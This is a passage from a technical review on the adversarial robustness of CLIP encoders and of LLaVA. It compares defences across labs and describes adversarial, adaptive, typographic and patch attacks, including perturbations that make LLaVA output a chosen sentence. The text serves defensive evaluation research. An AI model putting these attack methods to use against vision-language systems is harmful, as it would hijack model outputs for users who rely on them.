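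Results from supervised classifiers suggest that web images aren't essential, at least for robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced AdvXL, which was also trained adversarially on DataComp-1B and beat the previous record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points. UCSC-VLAA, which released the models, reports 71.0% for the largest. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.5% under AutoAttack using synthetic data. With enough synthetic images, training seems to work as well as it does with web images for a single test distribution. Neither result covers sketches or ObjectNet, where variety in the training images should matter more.

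### When two laboratories disagree

Published robust accuracies depend heavily on who trained and attacked the model. TGA-ZSR, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), fine-tunes CLIP so that the image regions relevant to the text stay the same under attack. Two other teams have tested it, along with older methods, at a training and test budget of 1/255:

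| Method | Xing and colleagues, PGD | Xing and colleagues, AutoAttack | Cui and colleagues, two attacks from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 33.8% | 32.2% | 38.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 35.9% | 33.9% | 42.7% |
| FARE | 21.9% | 21.0% | 38.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.9% | 0.07% | 37.7% |

For the first three methods, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the score by at most two points. TGA-ZSR has the highest score of the four under PGD, but under AutoAttack it scores the same as an undefended CLIP. Gradient masking could explain this drop, because AutoAttack includes two attacks that Cui and colleagues didn't run, and one of them uses no gradients. A fault in one team's training or testing could also explain it. Running AutoAttack's four attacks separately on the same weights would show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, TGA-ZSR's protection is unproven.

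FARE's two averages also differ, by 18 points. They cover partly different datasets, but TeCoA's averages differ by only six points, so the datasets can't explain the whole gap. Xing and colleagues computed the training perturbations in two PGD steps, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ten. When fine-tuning begins, FARE's loss has zero gradient at the unperturbed image, so a first step from there has no useful direction. An encoder trained against such weak attacks would resist strong ones less well. Low scores for a rival method may therefore reflect how it was retrained.

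### Changing the picture at test time

Some defences leave the encoder's weights alone and alter each incoming picture, which should preserve more of CLIP's accuracy under natural shift. Xing, Zhao and Sebe's method in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* is a counterattack. It builds on the false stability they had observed, in which random noise hardly moves the embedding of an attacked image. The defence looks for a stronger change than noise, one that moves the embedding as far as possible from where the attacker left it:

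$$c(x')=\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_c}{\arg\max}\ \|\phi(x'+\delta)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Here x′ is the picture as received and ε_c is the defender's own perturbation budget. The search needs no label because it only has to move the picture out of the region that the attack found. It can skip pictures whose embeddings are not unusually stable, which include most clean ones. Each picture it does process requires several passes through the encoder.

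The trouble with such a defence is that an attacker who knows about it can plan for it. An adaptive attack includes the counterattack in its own objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(x+\delta+c(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The attack searches for a picture that the model still gets wrong after the defence has changed it. The attacker could also stop near the class boundary, before the embedding becomes suspiciously stable. Accuracy against ordinary PGD is weak evidence of robustness to either strategy.

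JPEG compression, another change at test time, stopped most of Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks on ImageBind until they accounted for it in the optimisation. The same might happen to Nie and colleagues' defence, which processed attacked images and made many of Qwen2.5-VL's captions correct again. They tested it against M-Attack, which is older than the defence and was not designed to get past it, so the result applies to attackers who don't know about the processing.

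Fine-tuned encoders are easier to evaluate because the defence is in the weights, so a standard white-box attack already accounts for it. The attack still has to be strong enough, as the TGA-ZSR results show.

### Chat models, written words and patches

Chat systems can use a defended encoder in place of the original. Schlarmann and colleagues put theirs into LLaVA without retraining anything else, then ran the attack meant to make the model output an exact sentence. At a budget of 4/255, it succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP and in none with encoders trained at that budget. Wang and colleagues' measurements show that defended encoders reduce ordinary performance. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions, and its last two columns give accuracy on general questions about pictures (VQAv2) and on questions about text in pictures (TextVQA).

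| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions at 4/255 | VQAv2, no attack | TextVQA, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 37.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 61.8% | 19.5% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 42.7% |

The fine-tuned encoders most impair LLaVA's ability to read text in images. With FARE, LLaVA loses 7% of its accuracy on general questions and 29% on questions about text. With TeCoA, it loses 14% and 47%, respectively. ΔCLIP shows no such loss, perhaps partly because its larger images make letters easier to distinguish.

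The little evidence available suggests that defended CLIP models are no less vulnerable to typographic attacks, even if they read text less well. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found a defended CLIP less accurate than the ordinary one on RTA-100, the photographs with handwritten words. The defended model may also recognise the objects less well, which could offset any benefit from poorer reading. Its training covers changes of only a few steps per pixel value, too small to include the black letters of a note, and doesn't discourage the encoder from matching pictures of words with captions.

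Wang and colleagues noticed a connection between adversarial perturbations and typographic attacks in a version of LLaVA that combines ΔCLIP with further adversarial training of the whole chat model. At 16/255, perturbations meant to make the model output a certain sentence contained visible parts of that sentence, apparently because meaningless patterns no longer worked well. They suggest adding typographic attacks to the training but did not try it.

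For patches the evidence is only indirect. In the linear model, a patch that covers 5% of a picture is roughly as powerful as a change of 6/255 to every pixel value, which is already more than the 4/255 these encoders were trained to resist. Protection beyond that training budget is possible, but FARE doesn't provide it reliably. At 16/255, the attack on LLaVA produced the chosen sentence in 65% of attempts with FARE and 27% with TeCoA. With the strongest version of the double defence, it succeeded in two attempts out of 60.

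AdvXL also set a record under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels strongly. Such an attack is closer to a patch than an ℓ∞ attack is, though the altered pixels need not be adjacent. A direct test would be to compute a patch on the weights of FARE or ΔCLIP and compare its success with that of a same-sized patch made for the original CLIP.
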